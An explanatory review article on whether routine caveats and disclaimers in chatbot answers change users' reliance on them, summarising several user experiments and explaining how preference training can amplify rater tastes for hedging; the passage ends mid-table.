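# Do routine caveats in AI answers change what users do, or only please the people who rate them?

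## What counts as a caveat, and how its effects are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. The simplest remedy is a caveat, which is any wording in or around a model's answer that warns of its limits. Answers about a rash, a lease or a tax form often come with a reminder to double-check them, a suggestion to see a professional, or an admission of doubt. Researchers disagree about whether caveats change what people do with the answers, and about whether models learned to write them because the people who scored their answers in training liked them.

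Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen for a sore back. The answer reads:

> An occasional dose of ibuprofen is usually fine with lisinopril, but regular use can raise your blood pressure and strain your kidneys. I'm not sure whether three days in a row is short enough to be safe for you. Please ask your doctor or pharmacist before you take it.

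Below the chat window, in small grey type, stands the line "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

The grey line is a general disclaimer. It concerns the system as a whole, and the same words sit under a pancake recipe. The sentence about the doctor or pharmacist is a referral, which usually follows the topic: a question about drugs attracts one whether the answer is right or wrong. "I'm not sure whether three days in a row is short enough" is an answer-level hedge. It attaches doubt to one claim and leaves the claim about blood pressure standing. (Doubt need not take the form of words. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, also list confidence scores and coloured highlights.)

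How useful a caveat is to a reader depends on which answers it appears in, not just on its wording. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it hedges on 8 of the right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, hedged answers are right 44% of the time and unhedged ones 88% of the time, so checking only the hedged answers is a good use of a reader's effort. If it instead hedges on 24 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, which is 30% of each, hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80% of the time. A caveat that is equally frequent on right and wrong answers is a ritual caveat. General disclaimers are ritual by design, and an "I'm not sure, but" can be ritual too, even if it sounds sincere.

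A ritual caveat cannot help anyone pick out the answers that need checking, but it may still be useful. If it sends a patient to a pharmacist, the pharmacist may catch an error that the patient had no reason to suspect. A standing reminder may also make people more careful in general.

Whether a caveat affects users is a separate question from whether it pleases raters, the people who compare or score model answers to produce training data. A caveat could do both, if raters like hedges because hedges are useful. It could help users even if raters mark it down as tiresome. It could also do neither and be included because a company's lawyers want it. Researchers therefore cannot learn where a caveat came from by experimenting on users, or learn what users do from a record of raters' choices.

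### From noticing a warning to acting on it

Before a caveat can change a decision, the person with the sore back has to notice it, doubt the answer and check it (by ringing the pharmacist, say), and then do something other than what the answer suggested. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate the later steps into scepticism, verification and reliance. They also subdivide verification, because a person can try to check an answer and still miss the error.

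People skip steps. Someone may doubt the ibuprofen answer but take the tablets anyway because the pharmacy is shut, or reject the whole answer without checking anything. This makes results hard to interpret when a study examines only the last step, as 10 of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review do. If a warning doesn't change behaviour, perhaps nobody saw it, or everybody saw it, checked the answer and found it sound. The warning would need a bigger font only in the first case.

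Measuring reliance requires watching what people do, not just asking how much they trust the system, because reliance means acting on the answer and trust is an attitude. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Either trust or reliance can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

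### Measuring reliance

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Psychologists call this the judge–advisor system and used it with human advisers long before chatbots. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in steps like these. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed a person's answer or the person would have given the same answer anyway.

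For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. This gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully.

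People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves. If their own estimate and the adviser's are independent and equally good, they should move halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) put the typical weight at about 0.3 in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. Across 129 datasets, they found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded expert. A general disclaimer is a sort of mild description of the adviser. If it works the way these descriptions did, a fair guess at its effect is the five percentage points between "neutral" and "low".

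The same average on this measure can reflect different behavior. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that a mean of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way to the advice, or from people who ignore it seven times in ten and adopt it fully the other three. So if a caveat lowers the mean from 0.4 to 0.3, it may have made everyone move slightly less toward the advice, or it may have led people to ignore the advice in one of every four cases where they would have fully adopted it. The formula can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator is small. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report a participant who guessed 600 beans in a jar, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. They dropped such cases.

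Weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good, so Bo and colleagues added measures that do. Their 400 participants answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the contents of jars, with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For one group, all advice ended with the same disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". This was a ritual caveat because it followed good and bad advice alike.

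The analysis covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, because a person who already agrees has no decision to make. These cases have four possible outcomes.

| | Advice would improve the answer | Advice would not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | right decision | overreliance |
| Person keeps their own answer | underreliance | right decision |

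Bo and colleagues compute three figures from these counts. Relative LLM reliance, or RLR, is the share of good advice that people follow. Relative self-reliance, RSR, is the share of bad advice that they turn down. The appropriate reliance ratio, ARR, divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice:

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{RLR}}{1 - \text{RSR}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, while a higher ratio means that they tell the two apart to some degree.

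Under these definitions, a person who starts with a wrong answer, gets different but equally wrong advice and keeps the original answer has made a right decision, although the final answer is still wrong. For the jars, researchers must also choose how far a person has to move towards the advice to count as following it. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement, people relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials; when they required near-total adoption, the figure was 32.7%. Decisions are also scored by outcome, so a sensible policy can be counted as overreliance when the advice happens to be wrong. Passi and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's objection that if a person is right 60% of the time and the machine 99.999% of the time, following the machine is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

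### How general caution can look like better judgment

A warning can raise the ratio without increasing the number of right decisions people make. Suppose people follow 60 of 100 pieces of good advice and 40 of 100 pieces of bad advice. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and they make 120 right decisions by following 60 good pieces and rejecting 60 bad ones. If a warning makes them follow 10 fewer pieces of each kind, the ratio rises to 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, but they still make 120 right decisions.

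| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | RLR | RSR | ARR | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 120 |
| Warning: 10 fewer of each | 50 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.67 | 120 |
| Stronger warning: 30 fewer of each | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 120 |
| Warning: a quarter fewer of each | 45 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 115 |

The ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67, although users are no better at spotting bad advice. They follow ten fewer good tips and ten fewer bad ones. A harsher warning doubles the original ratio to 3, but the number of right decisions stays at 120. In the last row, caution reduces the following of good and bad advice by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same while the number of right decisions falls. A rise in the ratio is therefore weak evidence of better judgment unless RLR does not fall.

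The even split between good and bad advice also makes warnings look more helpful. Bo and colleagues deliberately used a roughly even split to see how people handle both kinds, and they say it does not reflect the model's real accuracy. If 180 of the 200 pieces of advice were good, people would make 108 + 12 = 120 right decisions at the follow rates in the top row, and 90 + 14 = 104 with the milder warning. The ratio would still rise from 1.5 to 1.67, but people would make 16 fewer right decisions, and the loss from general caution grows as the model gets more accurate.

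*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer, regardless of who is right. It then compares the person's score with those of two ideal decision-makers. The first is perfectly rational and has the same information as the person. The second is also rational but must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, though it can choose when. The gap between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, which is what the person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the second ideal score and the person's own is the discrimination loss, which is what the person loses by following the AI on the wrong occasions. Both losses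 are measured in payoff, so a warning that leaves the number of right decisions at 120 doesn't change their sum, even if the ratio changes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with the same problem. Explanations attached to AI advice raised measured appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often tends to increase the number of right decisions, and anything that makes them warier tends to reduce it.

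### How preference training works

Explaining where caveats come from requires some background on how language models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it so that it answers the way they want. One part of this adjustment is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its outline is still useful.

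It starts with two or more answers to the same prompt. For the ibuprofen question, these could be two answers that are identical except that only one includes the pharmacist sentence.

A rater then chooses the better answer. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the preference data are quite noisy.

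Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices. If answers *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to both does not change the probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If raters pick the version with the pharmacist sentence 60 times in 100, the fitted difference is ln(60/40), about 0.41.

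Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting too far from the model they started with. This step can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of one wording over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where Δr is the gap in their scores. With a gap of 0.41 and an illustrative β of 0.1, that factor is about 58. A model that began by adding the pharmacist sentence half the time would end up adding it about 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the answer without it. Real training stops short of the optimum, and real answers differ in more than one sentence, but training still pushes the model toward the wording raters prefer. If raters lean slightly against hedges, training removes them in the same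 way.

Lambert describes preference tuning as one stage among several, and language models known as LLM judges now do much of the rating in place of people. Some choose between answers using written principles. Others grade against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and a criterion could add or subtract points for a referral. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent and more biased. An LLM judge biased toward disclaimers would apply that bias to every answer it scored.

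The training signal is a judgment of the answer's text, no matter who makes it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not submitted the prompts themselves and could interpret a prompt differently from what its writer intended. The rater who prefers the ibuprofen answer with the sentence about the pharmacist is not the patient with the sore back, and the preference data don't show whether the patient called the pharmacist.

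## The view that caveats make users more careful

Some people think a patient who asks an AI about a sore back will call a pharmacist if the answer includes a sentence suggesting it. They argue that caveats make people check, and that checking usually confirms a right answer and often exposes a wrong one. If so, even a caveat added out of habit could reduce overreliance without making people reject good advice.

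Three experiments provide the best evidence that caveats make users more careful. Researchers ran them in 2023 and 2024 with systems that are now far out of date (Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They tested how people react to words, which should change more slowly than the models do, though there are signs that people have changed too.

### Doubt at the start of a medical answer

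Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer and that a quick web search doesn't settle. Three groups saw Copilot's answers from July 2023, presented as the work of a fictional "AI System A". A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four, so a participant who always copied it would score 50%.

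Kim and colleagues showed one group plain answers. In the second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were routine caveats that did not depend on how reliable an answer was.

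| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

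First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the system's answers by 6.1 points and raised their accuracy by 8.9 points. Both differences were statistically significant. People who never saw the system's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time. Seeing plain answers raised agreement by 22.5 points, and adding first-person hedges to half of them reversed about a quarter of that increase. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but these differences could be due to chance.

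The accuracy gain came from questions the system got wrong, as the optimistic view predicts. On those questions, people who saw first-person hedges were right 47.8% of the time, against 33.0% for people who saw plain answers. When the system was right, the hedges did not reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory, so it carries less weight than the main result, which they had committed to testing before they collected data.

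Still, the people with no AI did best. Hedges undid most of the harm caused by a system that was right about half the time, and participants would have done about as well by ignoring it and searching for themselves. That doesn't count against hedges in particular, but it limits what we can conclude from an accuracy of 72.8%.

### What people did with the hedged answers

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group gives a stranger picture.

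| | First-person group: no hedge | First-person group: hedge | Impersonal group: no hedge | Impersonal group: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| Correct when the system was right | 92–93% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Said they used the system's answer | 73.2% | 57.4% | 79.7% | 62.9% |
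| Said they searched the internet | 23.0% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |

In the impersonal group, agreement dropped by nearly 14 points on the hedged answers, which was significant. In the first-person group, it dropped by about 6 points, which was not. The impersonal wording therefore had the larger effect within its own group, even though it had the smaller effect in the comparison between groups.

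A likely explanation is that first-person doubt spilled over onto answers that had no hedge. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group still got 43.6% right, about ten points better than people who never saw a hedge at all. The impersonal group got 32.8%, which is no better. The participants' own explanations of the hedges fit this. In the first-person group 20.7% put the doubt down to limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. Doubt about a system carries over to its next answer, while doubt about a question has no reason to. (This is an inference from separately fitted estimates. The experiment didn't test it.)

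If this is right, a first-person hedge works partly as a general disclaimer, so it also affects how users treat unhedged answers. The 6-point drop within the group then understates the effect of the hedges, because those unhedged answers are the baseline.

People in the first-person group reported searching the internet on 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". People in the impersonal group also spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers. But in the first-person group, recorded clicks on the system's linked sources didn't rise on hedged answers, and if anything they fell.

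*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a small pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park from November 2025, found that people opened sources more often when answers included a caveat. Participants answered quiz questions with a chatbot that cited a source for each answer, sometimes relevant and sometimes unrelated. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After looking, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source didn't. These results fit the supporters' account of how caveats make users more careful, but the study had only six participants.

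Most participants who saw the hedges (102 of 186) also thought the system hedged because it had trouble with that particular question, but the hedges were random. A handful guessed at other motives, such as avoiding blame. The mistaken belief probably helped, because someone who thinks a hedge marks a weak answer has a reason to check that answer. That benefit depends on people not noticing that the hedges are random.

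First-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale, while impersonal ones didn't. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness hardly changed (3.90 and 3.86), so people seem to have wanted the system less without thinking much worse of it. One complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". Their reluctance was sensible in this experiment, since people did better without the system, but if a system were nearly always right, people would lose out by using it less.

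### Hedging a system that is usually right

The even split of right and wrong answers flatters hedges, much as it flatters warnings in general. An impersonal hedge cost people 11.7 points of accuracy on right answers and gained them 15.2 on wrong ones. At an even split that is a small net gain. Suppose people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time and hedged every answer. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, would be

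$$0.1 \times 15.2 - 0.9 \times 11.7 \approx -9.0$$

Gains and losses break even when the system is right about 57% of the time. First-person hedges do better by this measure, because they lost only three or four points on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones. They would break even at an accuracy of around 70% and lose about two points overall at 90%.

The comparison between groups is more favorable to hedges. In it, first-person hedges did no harm when the system's answer was right, and the same calculation at 90% accuracy gives a gain of about three points. The comparison within the group leaves out the spillover, so which figure to believe depends on whether the spillover is real. People would presumably also treat a system that was usually right differently, whether or not it hedged. The experiment therefore shows that random first-person hedges helped people using a very unreliable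 system, but it remains uncertain whether they would help or harm people using a reliable one.

Other limits matter less. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under rules fixed in advance, which mostly reflects how poor crowdwork data had become by September 2023. Participants answered set questions and weren't worried about their own symptoms, and each person saw only four hedges.

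UC Irvine (2025) reported a related benefit, which is that uncertainty phrasing can help people judge how accurate an answer is. This finding concerns their judgement of the answer, not how much they rely on it.

### A fixed disclaimer against cleverer devices

Kim and colleagues attached expressions of doubt to individual answers. In an experiment using LSAT questions and bean jars, Bo and colleagues tested a much cruder caveat, the same reminder to verify after every piece of advice. They compared it with two interventions that took more work to build.

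One device was uncertainty highlighting. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Bo and colleagues marked words or parts of words in strong red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pale red if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The other device left the answer implicit. On the logic questions, the advice argued for an option without naming it, and on the jar questions, it stopped before the last step of the calculation, so people had to reach the answer themselves.

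Each participant answered two questions of each type. The results for the logic questions were as follows.

| Logic questions | Good advice followed (RLR) | Bad advice rejected (RSR) | Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 (p = .2) | 0.56 (p = .05) | 1.62 (p = .04) |
| Highlighting | 0.52 (p = .1) | 0.62 (p = .01) | 1.35 (p = .2) |
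| Implicit answer | 0.58 (p = .2) | 0.63 (p = .002) | 1.54 (p = .09) |

The disclaimer was the only device that raised the appropriate reliance ratio significantly. General caution doesn't explain the rise, because people followed no less of the good advice. The two cleverer devices got people to reject more bad advice than the disclaimer did, at the price of apparently following less good advice too. (Those losses weren't significant either, so some of the contrast could be noise.)

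The disclaimer had other advantages. It added hardly any time, while the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice for the jars. Among people who followed the advice on the logic questions, only those with the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good. This is notable because, across all groups, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow advice than after right ones.

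On the jars the pattern disappears. The table shows the disclaimer's results under the three definitions of following advice that Bo and colleagues tried.

| Jars: what counts as following | RLR, plain → disclaimer | RSR, plain → disclaimer | ARR, plain → disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement towards the advice | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.15 → 0.22 | 1.07 → 1.17 (p = .2) |
| More than halfway | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 1.32 → 1.38 (p = .4) |
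| Near-total adoption | 0.47 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.79 | 1.45 → 1.91 (p = .2) |

The last row looks like plain caution. With the disclaimer, people fully adopted bad advice 21% of the time instead of 32%, a significant fall. They also fully adopted good advice 39% of the time instead of 47%, but that fall could be chance. The disclaimer also lowered the average weight of advice on the jars.

The reminder to verify helped with the logic questions but not with the jellybean jars. Bo and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed advice on the jars led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it. Another possibility is that participants had no way to check the advice on the jars. The instructions ruled out outside help, so they could verify an answer only by thinking again. That works for a logic question, because everything needed to find the flaw is on the page, but looking again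 at a photograph of 856 jellybeans doesn't tell anyone much. If this is right, a disclaimer works only where checking is possible and fairly easy, which would fit the searches that Kim's participants reported.

The result for the logic questions is also fragile. Across every device, both tasks and all three definitions, the paper compares the ratio with plain advice twelve times, and one comparison has a p-value below .05. One such result in twelve wouldn't be surprising even if none of the devices worked. The logic task had only two questions, so a quirk in either could affect the result a good deal.

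No group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the plain-advice group on either task. On the logic questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after people saw the advice. It would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen correctly whenever their first answer or the advice was right. With the disclaimer, most of that gap remained. The researchers chose the sample size to detect changes in the ratio, so they could have missed a small gain in accuracy, but the better ratio came with little improvement in users' answers.

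### A tutor that gave bad advice

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with disclaimers in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university. The students had something at stake, since the assignment earned bonus marks. Of the 219 enrolled, 199 completed it, and 188 of those used a chatbot tutor built on GPT-4. For the disclaimer group, the tutor's hidden instructions had it end every reply with a warning about its limits, such as a reminder to verify the information.

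The first question had five options, any number of which could be correct. Students answered it alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor was bad at this question, which accidentally made it a good test of overreliance. Students tended to ask whether a particular option was correct, and the tutor tended to agree. Consulting it lowered their scores by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

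| First question | Disclaimer | No disclaimer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in mark (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Average number of selections changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Average words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

The students who saw disclaimers lost about a third as much. But marks varied so much between students that the difference is only about 0.27 of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect. The difference in the number of selections changed, the most direct measure of the tutor's influence, is about 0.19 of a standard deviation. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The abstract's claim that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" overreliance is about right. The claim in the paper's discussion, without the "may", that disclaimers improved performance is stronger than these numbers support.

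The significant difference was that students who saw disclaimers sent longer messages. Bo and colleagues suggest that the warnings prompted them to add more explanation and detail. Doing so would be a form of care, but message length is an indirect sign of it, and no student mentioned the disclaimers in the written comments.

A deeper problem with counting this experiment for the optimistic view is that the tutor's advice on this question was mostly unhelpful, so anything that made students listen to it less would have saved them marks. The experiment can't show whether they would also have ignored a good tutor. The comparison also may not isolate the caveat, because the tutor wrote its replies live and the instruction to warn students about accuracy may have changed more than the last sentence.

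The classroom setting is more realistic because the students were working for marks and had a tutor they could question. They arrived sceptical, rating their trust in chatbot answers at 3.15 out of 7, and some said afterwards that they would rather have guaranteed accuracy than have to check the answers themselves. If a disclaimer can still influence such students, even slightly, its effect isn't limited to crowdworkers answering trivia.

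### Few questions, many errors and a new warning

All three experiments tested caveats under favourable conditions, with short exposure and frequent errors. Kim's participants saw eight answers in about 20 minutes, those in the experiment with logic questions and jars saw four pieces of advice in about 10, and the main classroom result comes from a single question. Participants who checked had a good chance of finding an error, whereas someone who checks a system that is wrong one time in twenty usually won't find one.

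The participants were also seeing this warning, in this place, for the first time, although they weren't new to chatbots. About half of those in the LSAT and jar experiment used one at least weekly, and the students called themselves familiar with them. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new users or in occasional use, because people may come to ignore it.

Later studies have not clearly reproduced these results. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers were ineffective even among young, technically literate people, but it relied on ratings from 52 respondents and didn't measure what they did. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran an experiment closer to Kim's. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions adapted from the same collection, and half the system's answers were again wrong. One group saw a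 bar showing how uncertain the model was about its whole answer, instead of a sentence expressing doubt. Agreement was 65.7% in this group and 67.4% among people who saw no such display, while accuracy was 61.7% and 65.7%. Neither difference was significant.

Two other displays had effects that supporters of caveats wouldn't want. Shading individual words by their uncertainty raised agreement to 73.0% without a significant change in accuracy. With a diagram that gave an uncertainty figure for each step of the argument, people opened the system's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% with no display, and searched the web less too. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. None of these displays is a plain "I'm not sure", so the results don't overturn Kim's, but they do count against the idea that any sign of doubt makes people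 check.

In the newer study, participants who saw no display went along with wrong answers about half the time. Kim's participants in 2023 did so 67% of the time with plain answers and 52% of the time with first-person hedges. The newer group was therefore about as careful without a caveat as Kim's was with one. Many in the newer study wrote that they knew AI made mistakes and routinely checked its answers. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the newer study required a degree and put a search panel on the screen. But if even part of the difference comes from experience with chatbots, caveats can reduce overreliance less now than they could in 2023.

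## The view that general warnings leave behaviour unchanged

People who use chatbots every week have probably read hundreds of times that AI can make mistakes. Some researchers think that showing them this disclaimer again does nothing. The person with the sore back already knows that AI can be wrong, and the disclaimer doesn't show whether the ibuprofen answer is wrong. If so, people could notice and believe a general disclaimer and still act as they would have without it.

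A stronger version of this view holds that warnings make users trust a system more, because disclosing its faults makes it seem honest. There is much less evidence for this claim.

### A trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that ChatGPT itself displays, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short, deliberately ambiguous clinical cases, each with signs of two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, each student saw feedback under ChatGPT's name that favoured the other and explained why. The student could then change or keep their answer. One randomly chosen group also saw the warning, displayed prominently.

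Students who saw the warning switched in 15.9% of cases, and students who didn't switched in 15.3%. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. (A ratio of 1 would mean that the warning made no difference, and a ratio below 1 that it made switching less likely.)

The warning may have had one small effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). Similarly, database students wrote longer messages when their tutor's replies carried disclaimers. If the difference is real, the warning led more students to explain why they rejected the AI's advice, but they would have rejected it anyway.

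Either diagnosis was defensible, so switching was neither a good decision nor a bad one. The trial can measure how much students relied on the advice, but it can't show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad.

### How much the trial can rule out

The confidence interval is so wide that the data are compatible with a warning that halves switching or one that doubles it. From a switching rate of 15.3%, an odds ratio of 0.46 would lower the rate to about 8%, and a ratio of 2.59 would raise it to about 32%.

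Those extremes are somewhat exaggerated because the ratio comes from a mixed-effects model. Such a model estimates the change in odds for a given student, and the resulting ratio tends to be further from 1 than the ratio for a whole group. A rough calculation from the raw percentages, assuming groups of equal size, gives an uncertainty of 6 to 10 percentage points either way, depending on how similar each student's three decisions were. Even if the uncertainty is only 6 points, the warning could have prevented a third of the switches.

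The trial therefore doesn't contradict Bo and colleagues' experiment on logic questions, where a disclaimer made people follow bad advice about a fifth less often. The same reduction among the medical students would have lowered switching from 15.3% to about 12%. Kıyak and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,800 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and they had about 280. Their result is too imprecise to justify the word "Fail" in the paper's title.

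Kıyak and colleagues raise another reason for caution themselves. They calculated a weight of advice of 0.15, half the usual 0.30, and concluded that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could reduce it by almost nothing. They propose a credibility threshold below which further warnings hardly matter. If they are right, we can infer little from the result about lay people who accept most of what a chatbot tells them.

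The comparison with 0.30 is weaker than it looks, though. With only two options, a student either switches, for a weight of one, or stays, for a weight of zero, so the average weight is the share of cases in which students switched. (The reported standard deviation, 0.36, is what yes-or-no data at this rate would give.) The usual figure comes from studies like those that Bailey and colleagues pooled, in which people adjust an estimate and can move part of the way towards the advice.

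Suppose a student is 80% sure of her first diagnosis and moves 30% of the way towards certainty in the other. She is still 56% sure of the first, so she keeps it. Anyone who starts more than about 71% sure and moves by the same proportion will also keep theirs. Students could therefore be taking an ordinary amount of advice even if only 15% of them switch, and a warning could change their confidence without changing any diagnosis.

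There were still few switches for the warning to prevent. But the trial didn't vary the adviser's initial credibility, so the threshold remains a guess about why the warning had no visible effect.

### A verdict that rests on three studies

A June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues appears to give this view broader support. They describe general warnings as among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, and find that these warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. They argue that this is because a general warning reminds people that errors are possible without directing them to the risky part of an answer or making it easier to check.

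Only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning: the trial with medical students, the experiment with logic questions and bean jars, and Spearing and colleagues' study of misinformation. The experiment's results on the logic questions contradicted the review's verdict. The ranking is based almost entirely on these three studies, so the review shouldn't count as further evidence alongside them.

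Blanchard and colleagues also call the experiment with logic questions and jars the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Their own table, however, lists it as measuring only reliance, not scepticism. The idea may well be right, but only a study that measured both can support it.

### Distrusting AI and believing it anyway

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, measured something close to both. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone, which the researchers had ChatGPT write. A control group read about a retiring radio host.

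Some readers then saw the standard line, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others had first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and answered eight questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article containing invented experts and statistics. It dropped the short disclaimer, lengthened the passage about AI to 301 words and added a correction. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it listed the main criticisms of the theory.

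| What readers saw with the article | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article on their views |
|---|---|---|
| Short disclaimer (first experiment) | no significant change | no significant change (p = .64) |
| 174-word passage about AI (first experiment) | lower | no significant change (p = .60) |
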